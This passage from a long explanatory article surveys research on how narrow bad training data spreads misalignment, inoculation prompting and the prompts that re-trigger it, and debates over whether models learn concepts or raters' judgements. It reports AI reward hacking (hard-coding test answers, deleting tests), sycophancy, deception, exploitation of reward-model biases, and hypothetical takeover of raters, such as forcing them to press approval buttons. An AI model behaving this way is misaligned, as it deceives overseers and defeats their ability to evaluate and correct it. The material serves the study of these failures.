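Small selections differed even more. Training on one 5% selection of the bad data, about 295 examples, produced up to 60% misaligned answers, while another of the same size produced only 20%. Random 5% selections did slightly more harm than the whole dataset. The number of bad examples is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do, and removing many of them may achieve little because the model can learn much the same thing from the rest.

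Removing the examples that looked worst didn't help much either. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, rated all the career advice as unsafe, and removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference. Paulo and colleagues also found that influence scores worked best on the model used to produce them, so a developer can't fully rely on a list of dangerous examples made for another model. Developers also need to know which behaviour to look for before they can calculate the scores. The researchers calculated theirs from the model's answers to test questions, although using half of the questions worked as well as using all of them.

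### Good data can hide the problem

In practice, bad examples are usually a small share of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless chats. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. But when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code.

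In the two-feature example, the harmless chats contain the general feature without the code feature, so training on them lowers the general weight again. The code weight then accounts for nearly all of the rise from −5 to 3. The chance of a harmful reply returns to about 0.7% for the gardening question and stays at 95% for programming. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

The cue can be a harmless topic, such as fishing. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes contained poison, and all the poisoned ones were for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who tested the model only on general questions would have missed this.

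Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better than mixing the two. After training on 10,000 harmless chats, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also keep the bad examples and change the request, as the security-class comparison suggests. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model.

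Tan and colleagues trained models on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers teaches a model both habits. When the researchers trained with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and then removed it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They also trained models on insecure code and two other narrow datasets under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This nearly eliminated misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The models still wrote insecure code, so the prompt had limited the error's spread without correcting it.

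The factor $1-p$ in the formula plausibly explains why this works. Without an instruction, the model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.7%, so $1-p$ is 0.99. If an instruction raises the probability to 95% before training starts, $1-p$ is 0.05, and each step changes the weights by about a twentieth as much. Tan and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which the prompt makes the examples less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not flaws gave no protection.

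*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "explaining away" a trait, and compares it with subtracting the trait's contribution from the reward, as in the proposed penalty for sycophancy. Either way, the model can fit the training signal without making the trait part of its general behaviour. An explanation elsewhere in the training data may not be enough, since *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests without doing the job.

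Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to data that misrepresented the task. In one experiment, every program in the training data passed the one visible test by hard-coding the answer. For two of the four training prompts that asked for such cheating, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately created a coverage gap by selecting restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambience always had high ratings and the others never did. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. A training prompt with an instruction to rate ambience reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed selection. This worked without adding the missing reviews, but it required someone to know what was wrong with the selection and describe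 it. Prompts that named a different feature, such as food, did much worse.

The wording can matter a great deal. For a dataset that taught sycophancy, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidate prompts on the untrained model and choosing the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, prompts that brought out more of it also tended to give more protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions at all, so the test was uninformative.

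### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation makes bad behaviour depend on the training prompt, so a user may be able to bring it back by supplying that prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, against five sets of bad advice. On average, the model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt.

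A prompt that asks for malice might elicit some regardless of the model's training, but harmless prompts can also elicit misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, inoculated against insecure code, gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described it as truth-seeking or honest. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

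After training on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in a particular question format. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to almost nothing in most runs, but using the same prompt after training raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often made the model call itself Hitler again. With a different inoculation prompt, far fewer instructions triggered the behaviour, so the size of the problem varies with the prompt used in training.

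Kwon and colleagues looked for a way to predict which prompts would act as triggers. They found that comparing a prompt's activations with those the model had during inoculated training was a better guide than comparing wording. For misaligned answers, similarity of activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a prompt's effect on the smaller of two models and 0.77 on the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity of meaning. A developer could use this measure to search for triggers before releasing a model, but would need access to the model's activations. The evidence covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

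A few clean examples can make a model less likely to show an unwanted behaviour when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used datasets in which 5% of the examples showed the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. The researchers repeated these clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training run, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculated all the other examples. Across six combinations of models and traits, this reduced the unprompted unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than inoculating every example.

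Putting bad examples in the clean set substantially increased the leakage, whereas putting good examples among the inoculated ones made little difference. Inoculating an example is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about it.

Another approach is to use an inoculation prompt that users cannot type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) added an invented word to a model's vocabulary, trained the word to stand for the bad behaviour, used it as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment. After training on reckless sports advice, one model inoculated with the invented word gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time when a user typed the usual English prompt, compared with 32% when it was inoculated in English.

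How a developer trains such a word matters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also used a special token, but placed it in English sentences about a quarantined environment, and prompts that mentioned "quarantine mode" still increased misalignment. Africa and Holmes's method failed for sycophancy and harassment. They conclude that the method hides bad behaviour without deleting it. In two of the three models they tested, an attacker with access to the model's parameters could recover part of that behaviour.

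### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores its own answers receive, so it can learn reward hacking if the scoring is flawed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers reported that inoculation reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the company's own training. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

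Dubiński and colleagues found two possible reasons why inoculation might work better in reinforcement learning. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, instead of another model's, reduced misalignment under the original prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. For a different model, including written reasoning in the training data helped reduce it from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning might state that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the model another explanation for the bad example. The researchers imitated only parts of reinforcement learning, so these results may not hold in a full training run.

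Direct tests have given mixed results on whether inoculation stops the reward hacking itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly all the time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports only partial and inconsistent protection for a smaller model trained on programming problems. That model also missed most of the accuracy gain it would normally have made, and under some prompts it did worse than before training. Africa and Holmes cite another study that found partial protection. Inoculation can work in reinforcement learning, but a developer can't assume it will work on a new model or task.

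### Training on reasons

Good examples also differ in how widely they affect behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on chats about users' ethical dilemmas improved Claude's own conduct on a very different test. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not results on separate audits.

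A model can fit a set of similar cases by learning a rule that applies only to them, just as the model trained on poisoned recipes misbehaved only on topics related to fish. Reasons apply to many situations, so training on them may tie good behaviour to more general features. The result also shows that a test can mislead, because a developer who looked only at this one would have thought that training on similar cases had worked.

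In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Yet a few hundred pieces of bad career advice can affect a model's answers on almost anything. One possible reason is that the effect of a training example scales with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to that example. A model that behaves well most of the time already gives good replies a high probability, so more good examples change it very little, while bad examples, which it gives a low probability, change it a lot.

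## Whether a model learns the concept or the rater's judgement of it

A chatbot trained on people's ratings might learn to give good answers or to give answers that people rate highly. These are the same answers when the raters are right, so a developer can't easily tell from ordinary use which one the model has learned. Alignment researchers disagree about which a very capable model would learn, and about how bad it would be if the model pursued high ratings.

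### The argument from predictable errors

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a 43-point list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, would by default kill everyone. In point 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. He calls this a fact about the environment, not about any particular AI, because every good enough learner would find the same pattern. A model that learns the ratings accurately would therefore have a wrong picture of what people want, and he says that perfectly learning and maximising the ratings would kill the raters.

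The argument involves three separate claims, that ratings are systematically wrong, that a model trained on them comes to pursue high ratings, and that pursuing ratings hard enough is catastrophic. There is good evidence for the first, such as the measured preference for agreeable replies. In point 20, Yudkowsky argues that the result would be lethal if a model pursued ratings, but he doesn't argue that a model will. Elsewhere in the list, he expects training to miss its target altogether. Natural selection favoured our ancestors strictly for leaving descendants, yet people don't explicitly pursue that goal, and they invented contraception. Point 20 is better read as a reply to anyone who thinks an AI would be safe if it learned perfectly from human feedback.

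A rough calculation shows how the amount of data affects the first part of the argument. Suppose raters are wrong about 1% of examples, in ways that a model could predict. A model that knows only the concept has to treat those errors as random, which costs it

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\approx0.081\text{ bits}$$

per label. A model that also predicts the errors saves this cost but has to store a description of the raters' habits. If the best explanation is the one with the shortest total description, those details are worth storing whenever they take less space than they save.

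| Labels | Largest description of the raters that pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 bytes |
| 100 million | 1 megabyte |
| 1 trillion | 10 gigabytes |

Neural networks don't weigh explanations in exactly this way, but "the concept plus some noise" is still the better explanation when there are few labels. With a huge dataset, even a very elaborate model of the raters is worth learning.

### Having a concept and aiming at it

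Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth went through the argument step by step in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre accepted that the ratings would be biased, but he didn't see why a reward model that was slightly off in a predictable direction should be lethal, when it might only lose some value where it was wrong.

Tyre imagined giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, such as picnics, reading on a rainy day, and enjoying camping, along with near misses such as hating camping. His own idea of happiness is vague, so the AI couldn't match it exactly, but he thought it might not have to. The examples would only need to constrain the concept along every dimension that matters. He wouldn't mind if the AI decided that simulated people having fun were as good as biological ones, but he would be horrified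 if it made people who went through the motions of having fun without being conscious. Perhaps a trillion examples would rule that out.

Wentworth raised a doubt about vague terms. If Alice wants a "flurgle" but isn't sure whether that means a chair, a petunia or a volcano, Bob doesn't satisfy her by giving her a petunia. Tyre replied that a trillion examples are more like a million rounds of twenty questions than like a single undefined word, which seems right, though incomplete.

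Wentworth's main objection was that he expected training to make the AI pursue high ratings rather than happiness. He thought the AI would form a roughly human concept of happiness, and could do so without labels, just by learning to predict the world. But a model can use a concept to understand people without making it the goal of its plans. In his picture, the AI also has a concept of the process that produces ratings, and training decides which of the two concepts steers its behaviour. Pursuing high ratings earns as much reward as pursuing happiness where the raters are right, and more where they are wrong. If someone did manage to make an AI pursue the "pretty good" concept of happiness, he thought it "might turn out alright".

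So a model could learn the concept from a trillion examples and still not have it as its goal. Wentworth's reasoning assumes that the model represents the rating process well enough to aim at it, and that training runs long enough for the model to learn where the ratings differ from the concept. The weak-to-strong experiments suggest that neither assumption is guaranteed to hold, since large pretrained students copied only some of their supervisors' mistakes, and copied more of them as training went on.

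### How wrong an approximation can be

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being good once people optimise for it. Tyre asked why this should be fatal if the measure is nearly right. Wentworth answered that optimising for an approximation does no great harm "as long as the approximation is accurate everywhere".

A short proof bears him out. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $a(x)$ the approximation, and suppose they never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If $x_a$ is the option that scores highest on the approximation and $x^*$ is the option that is really best, then

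$$f(x_a)\ \ge\ a(x_a)-\epsilon\ \ge\ a(x^*)-\epsilon\ \ge\ f(x^*)-2\epsilon$$

If the approximation is within $\epsilon$ of the true value for every option, choosing by it loses at most $2\epsilon$ in value, however thorough the search. But suppose there are 10,000 options worth between 0 and 1, and the approximation is exact for all but one, a worthless option that it scores at 10. The average error is only 0.001, but a thorough search will pick the worthless option every time, so an error rate measured on typical cases is a poor guide to what a strong optimiser will find.

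Tyre offered a counterexample from his own life. At twenty he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and drifted towards light, quick books. That didn't feel to him like a measure failing in unusual cases. It arguably fits Wentworth's account anyway, because page counts had never accurately measured the value of light books, and he had not been reading many of them before. Both men accepted that large errors don't matter for options that the approximation and the true values both rank very low, because nobody will choose them.

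Strong optimisation of a flawed measure doesn't always end badly. A commenter on the dialogue, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, considered a score $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, then among options with score $u$ the average true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\;u$$

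If true value and error have equal spreads, half of every gain in the score is real, at any level of selection. But when extreme errors are much more common than extreme value, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. Another commenter objected to assuming independence, since the error is the difference between the score and the truth and will usually be related to both. The optimistic case seems unlikely to hold for ratings, because a human rater can give top marks to a worthless output if it is a convincing enough fake.

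### What pursuing ratings might involve

Whether strong pursuit of ratings is catastrophic depends on what the AI's concept of the rating process refers to. Wentworth gave several possibilities. If the concept amounts to what a person would think after looking at a few snapshots of the world, the AI controls what appears in those snapshots and can do anything with the rest of the world. If it refers to the actual raters, the AI could lock them into mechanical suits that force their fingers to press the thumbs-up button. If it refers to the database where the ratings are stored, the AI fills the database with high ratings.

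Tyre pointed out that any sensible training would punish such behaviour severely. A developer could let the AI try the suits in a simulation and mark it down. Wentworth replied that a model which understood its own training would avoid the suits in the simulation because the real raters would disapprove. Once it had the chance to put those raters in suits, avoiding a bad mark would be a reason to do so, because nobody would be left to give one. The AI could behave this way without biding its time or even planning beyond the current task.

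These stories require an AI that chooses its actions by searching for whatever best serves an internal target, can seize the rating process, and operates where no one can stop it. Point 20 assumes all of this. In a system without those powers, a bias towards pleasing raters causes the more ordinary damage described in earlier sections.

### Simple values learned first

Tyre's best reply is that a model can learn simple moral lessons before it has a detailed picture of who rates it or how. Early in training, it can learn that stabbing or shooting people is bad, and perhaps that violating anyone's bodily autonomy is bad. These lessons are simpler than a theory of the rating process, so they might shape the model's motives first. A model that already cared about people's safety might then resist further changes to its values by giving the raters the answers they wanted, errors included, so that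 training had nothing to correct. Tyre noticed that he had talked himself into "a bizarre scenario".

His hope depends on the model generalising by the right amount. A model that generalises too little learns not to stab people with pine-handled knives, but not that stabbing them with birch-handled ones is also wrong. One that generalises too far treats every example as evidence about what raters reward, so it applies none of the simple lessons when raters are absent.

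Wentworth answered that simple lessons of this kind are like instincts, and that an AI is general to the extent that it instead models the world and searches for plans. He thought humans were an unusual mixture of the two, since they are barely intelligent enough to have built a civilisation, and that AI would probably depend less on instincts. He made an exception for an AI that becomes dangerous only after training, for instance because someone finds a better way to prompt it. Tyre was unconvinced, because GPT-4, then the most capable public model, seemed general to him even though it might be a collection of overlapping heuristics. He added that evolution failed to make people care about their genetic fitness but did remarkably well at making them care about status, even in cultures where the marks of status are entirely new.

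Some evidence supports Tyre's view that models learn the concept first and the supervisor's habits later. Neural networks tend to fit simpler patterns earlier in training, and the weak-to-strong students increasingly imitated their supervisors, as one would expect if Tyre is right about the order. Nobody has tested, in the form Tyre described, whether early lessons persist in a model capable of resisting change.

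### Concepts that different minds share

Much of this depends on whether an AI would have human concepts at all. Wentworth thought it would because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he explained in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Most details about a tree, such as the positions of its molecules, have no detectable effect on anything far away. The concept "tree" includes only the information that matters at a distance. Any system that has to predict the world with limited computing power would benefit from the same shortcut, so very different minds should arrive at it. Wentworth thought this explained why, in networks nobody taught about trees, researchers find single neurons or simple combinations of them that respond to trees. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

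Wentworth then described how biased ratings could produce a well-aligned AI. The ratings would have to be accurate enough to indicate human values, but noisy enough that the model never learns to score better by modelling the raters. The model would then use its existing concept of human values as a stand-in for the ratings. He put the chance of this at 10–20% even if the model has that concept, and warned that the window of suitable noise levels "may not even exist". The calculation above suggests why. Every added label makes predictable errors more worthwhile to model, so a larger dataset tends to close the window. Random errors help to keep it open, so this is one of the few situations where a developer might prefer noisier labels.

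Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of the hypothesis precise. Two agents make the same predictions about a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them by different hidden quantities. Wentworth and Lorell proved that one agent's quantity $\Lambda$ is guaranteed to be a function of whatever quantity the other agent uses if it meets two conditions:

$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

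The left-hand condition means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the observations have in common. The right-hand condition means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone. Temperature is their example. Two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one part from the details of the other. The proof works because anything you can work out from either observation is shared between them, and the other agent's hidden quantity has to account for everything the observations share. The guarantee fails without the right-hand condition, because the other agent could use $X_1$ itself as its hidden quantity. If the conditions hold approximately, the translation is approximate too.

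The theorem assumes that the agents agree on their predictions and on how to divide up the observations, and many pairs of observations have no single quantity that can be read off each of them. Happiness may not be such a quantity. In the dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth recalled research in which people's happiness in the moment matched neither what they remembered nor what they had predicted. At a theme park, he said, queues took up 95% of his time but perhaps 30% of his memories. If no single quantity can be read off all three measures, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an AI's concept of happiness will match ours.

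Even if an AI's concept matched the human one, the AI would not necessarily aim at it. "What people approve of" is also a useful concept for predicting the world, and it fits the ratings better.

Yudkowsky expects AI thinking to be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess was that he and Yudkowsky disagree on this point, and that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstractions. An AI with alien concepts would not already have the concept the labels are meant to teach, so even perfect labels would have to teach it from scratch.

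### Two ways to answer a question

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, gives a clear example of the choice between concept and rater. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. The AI's predictions are good enough that it must in some sense represent whether the diamond is there. The developers want to train a "reporter" that turns this internal knowledge into answers to plain questions, but they have only their own answers to train it on.

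One possible reporter, the direct translator, gives the answer that the AI's own model of the world implies. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Label from a person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | No | No | No |
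| A thief took it and left a photograph in front of the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

The developers can't tell the reporters apart using cases like those in the first two rows, however many they collect. In the last row the reporters give different answers, and the label matches the simulator's, which is wrong. If somebody checked the vault, the label would change to "No" and the simulator's answer would be marked wrong. But the developers could make that correction only for tricks they could uncover, and a reporter that simulated a better-informed person would pass that test too.

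In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) includes this among the difficulties he takes seriously. It can arise even if people make no mistakes in training, because an AI that understands the world already has a model of people and could quickly adapt it to predict their answers. Translating from the AI's own concepts might be harder to learn, especially if those concepts are alien. The argument assumes that the AI knows the answer and that people would be confidently wrong about some questions. Natural abstractions would make the translator simpler and so help it compete, but the simulator would still fit the last row better.

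### Preferences and mistakes

A developer might hope to subtract the errors after the fact, by having the AI study people's behaviour and work out what they really want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't support this, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's behaviour $\pi$ as the product of preferences $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure, mistakes included, that turns preferences into actions:

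$$\pi=p(R)$$

We observe only a person's behaviour $\pi$, and many pairs of a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ produce it. For example, at least three explanations predict that a man will keep eating cake after announcing a diet. He may want to be thin but have a weak will. He may want cake and plan well, in which case the announcement was insincere. Or he may hate cake and always choose the opposite of what he wants.

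When theories fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any can be. Describing someone as wanting exactly what he does adds hardly anything to a description of his behaviour. A realistic account, which lists human biases separately from human desires, is probably longer.

Their result resembles the earlier one about faulty medical records, where several possible true rates of illness fitted the same data. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's point 20, though the two are easy to confuse. An AI could predict every rating perfectly, errors included, even if nothing in the data showed which parts were errors.

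The argument assumes that behaviour is the only evidence available. People understand one another because they share assumptions, such as that someone who shouts in pain dislikes what is happening. A language model trained on many descriptions of weakness of will and regret may have learned the same assumptions. But using them means accepting a view about which human judgements count as mistakes, and more examples of behaviour can't supply that view.

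### Right answers inside models that give wrong ones

Researchers can test part of this by training a model to give wrong answers and looking for the right ones in its activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the early work that made such tests plausible. A 2022 study found that language models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct. Other researchers that year found directions in a model's activations that tracked truth, without using truth labels. A 2023 study used a model's internal states to predict whether a statement was true, even when the text was misleading.

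Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) came closer to the case of a biased rater in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on the models' activations for prompts without Bob. On prompts with Bob, the best probe recovered 89% of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, as measured by how well they ranked true statements above false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. So these models still represented the right answer internally while giving Bob's. But they had to answer correctly whenever Bob was absent, which gave them a use for the right answer that a model trained on only one group of raters would not have.

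In later work on a larger model, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a probe for Llama 3.3 70B. It caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones, but they considered it too weak to rely on as a defence. In the experiments on implanted false facts, even a strict probe failed on invented news. If a model learned about a subject only from biased training, it may not contain a right answer for a probe to find.

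These results support Wentworth's view that a model can have the concept while its answers follow something else. They leave the problem of the two reporters mostly unsolved, because a developer has to train or check the probe on questions whose answers people know. On those questions, a probe for the truth and a probe for what people believe give the same answers.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic also deliberately trained a model to pursue its raters' biases. They trained it on documents about the supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate in them, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of these quirks. The model went on to exploit others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. A language model can therefore have a general aim of doing what raters score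 highly, not just a collection of habits. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces that aim, because the researchers supplied both the description of the raters and the reward for exploiting their biases.

### Telling a model how reliable its evaluator is

If a model will learn its rater's judgement anyway, a developer could make use of that. Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt, so that the model learns what each kind of evaluator rewards. When people use the model, the prompt instead describes an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training. This differs from inoculation prompting, where the added text is removed after training.

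In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and no neutral text. When the training prompts described the slant and the test prompt said "UNBIASED", an AI judge rated 64.8% of pairs of replies on opposing views as even-handed. The figure was 49.8% without the descriptions and 49.4% when they were shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the method only partly reversed the effect of the slanted text. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training text, and the researchers treat the results as indicating only the direction of the effect.

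The other experiment dealt with sycophancy. Qwen2.5 7B had to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition as right or wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while accepting one earned $s$, the evaluator's "suggestibility", which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. At test time the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0.

| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
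|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages two different outcomes. In six of nine training runs, the model learned to follow the description, while in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as the original model.

The rewards make this test easier than it first appears. If $s$ was spread evenly over its range, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model without access to $s$ had no incentive to change. A model with access to $s$ earned more by rejecting wrong answers whenever $s$ was below 1, which would have been about half the time. That model had already produced the behaviour the researchers wanted during training, and only had to extend it from a suggestibility of 0.5 down to 0. The political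 experiment is closer to the hard case, because none of its training examples showed the wanted behaviour.

Both require the model's own idea of an ideal evaluator to be right. That seems a safe assumption for sums and political balance, which pretraining covers well. For questions where people are confidently wrong, "an ideal evaluator" could mean either of the two reporters.

### Christiano's disagreements

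In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted several parts of Yudkowsky's argument. He agreed that developers probably can't build a reward function that we would want an arbitrarily clever AI to optimise as hard as possible. He also agreed that a model trained on examples of niceness is more likely to imitate the physical process that produced the examples than to learn to be nice in general, and that training on a reward doesn't in general produce an AI motivated by reward.

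Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky are mostly about whether anyone has to face the problem in its extreme form. Yudkowsky describes a leap from weak systems, where training is safe, to powerful ones, where a mistake is fatal. Christiano saw no reason for a single leap, because developers can keep training models as they gradually improve and learn a great deal from failures along the way. He was most hopeful about reward functions that get smarter in step with the model. He also argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, so raters assisted by AI might keep up with a model that is better than they are. If so, the raters' errors would keep changing and shrinking, and the model would have no fixed set of errors to exploit. This requires checking to be easy for the judgements that matter, though, and Christiano himself warned that some bad actions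 might have no consequences a person could recognise for many years.

Later events have favoured Christiano's view of the pace of progress. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a non-specialist concluded that four years of AI development had been "kinder to Paul's predictions than to Eliezer's", and credited Christiano with foreseeing that models would train on many short tasks and work closely alongside people. This bears on whether there will be time to correct biased ratings, but it is weaker evidence about what goal a model learns from them.

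Readers of the reassessment disagreed about whether models learn the concept or the rater's judgement of it. One argued that no publicly known method reliably gives a model preferences about the world rather than about the signals it receives, and cited current models' tendency to seek the appearance of success. Another replied that newer models delete a program's tests to get a passing result less often than earlier ones did, so developers can evidently move a model's preferences towards the real goal. This decline is also consistent with the first reader's view, since a model that has learned which shortcuts its raters notice would stop deleting tests too.

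## What better labels can and cannot repair

A developer can try to improve the data in four ways: remove slips such as misclicks, add or train raters, check a small sample of labels against the concept itself, or change what the labels measure. Each can address some errors but not others.

| Repair | Errors it can reach | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removing slips | Labels that break the pattern in the rest of the data | Mistakes that are part of the pattern |
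| Adding or training raters | Habits that differ between raters; misunderstood instructions | Habits that all the raters share; instructions that ask for the wrong thing |
| Checking a random sample against the concept | Any error common enough to appear in the sample, including a consistent one | Rare errors, and mistakes by the people doing the checking |
| Changing what is measured | A label that records the wrong thing | Whatever is wrong with the new label |

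The health-care tool that predicted cost instead of illness shows how much the choice matters. Billing records contain few mistakes and don't depend on raters' opinions, so the first two repairs would have helped very little. Researchers found the error by comparing the tool's scores with patients' health, and they reduced it by using a different label.

### What agreement measures

Developers often judge raters by how well they agree with each other, but agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared how several kinds of rater judged whether a short text, such as a summary, is consistent with its source. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

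| Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers, three per example | 0.07 |
| Two experts, before discussion | 0.49 |
| The same experts, after discussion | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, with four versions of the prompt | 0.71 |
| PaLM2, with four versions of the prompt | 0.75 |

The last two rows measure each model's agreement with itself, which can be high even if its answers are consistently wrong. PaLM2 was more consistent than the experts were before they talked, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the experts because they saw only the 222 examples where the AI models' combined answer conflicted with the original label. On those examples, PaLM2's agreement with itself was 0.70.

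The experts agreed more after discussing their answers, perhaps because each pointed out details the other had missed. But agreement would have risen just as much if one had deferred to the other. In this task, they could check the source text to resolve disagreements, which raters of "toxicity" or "helpfulness" often can't do.

Training raters can fix a shared misunderstanding if somebody knows what the right judgement is. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 pairs of chatbot replies, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both scored replies on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. The researchers adjusted Bob's weights by comparing his labels with Alice's, and his agreement with her standard rose by 15.8%. The simulated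 problem was easier than it would be with people, because Alice and Bob always agreed on how correct or verbose a reply was.

### Flagging labels that a model disputes

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so developers use models to find the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method:

1. Train a model on part of the data and use it to predict the rest. Repeat with different parts until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
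2. For each category, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability that the model gives to that category. This average is the category's threshold.
3. For each example, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold, and pick the most probable of them. If it differs from the recorded label, flag the example.
4. Count the flagged examples for each pair of categories, which gives an estimate of how often one label turns into another.
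5. Remove the flagged examples and train again, giving extra weight to categories that lost many of their examples.

Separate thresholds help because a model may be habitually more confident about some categories than others.

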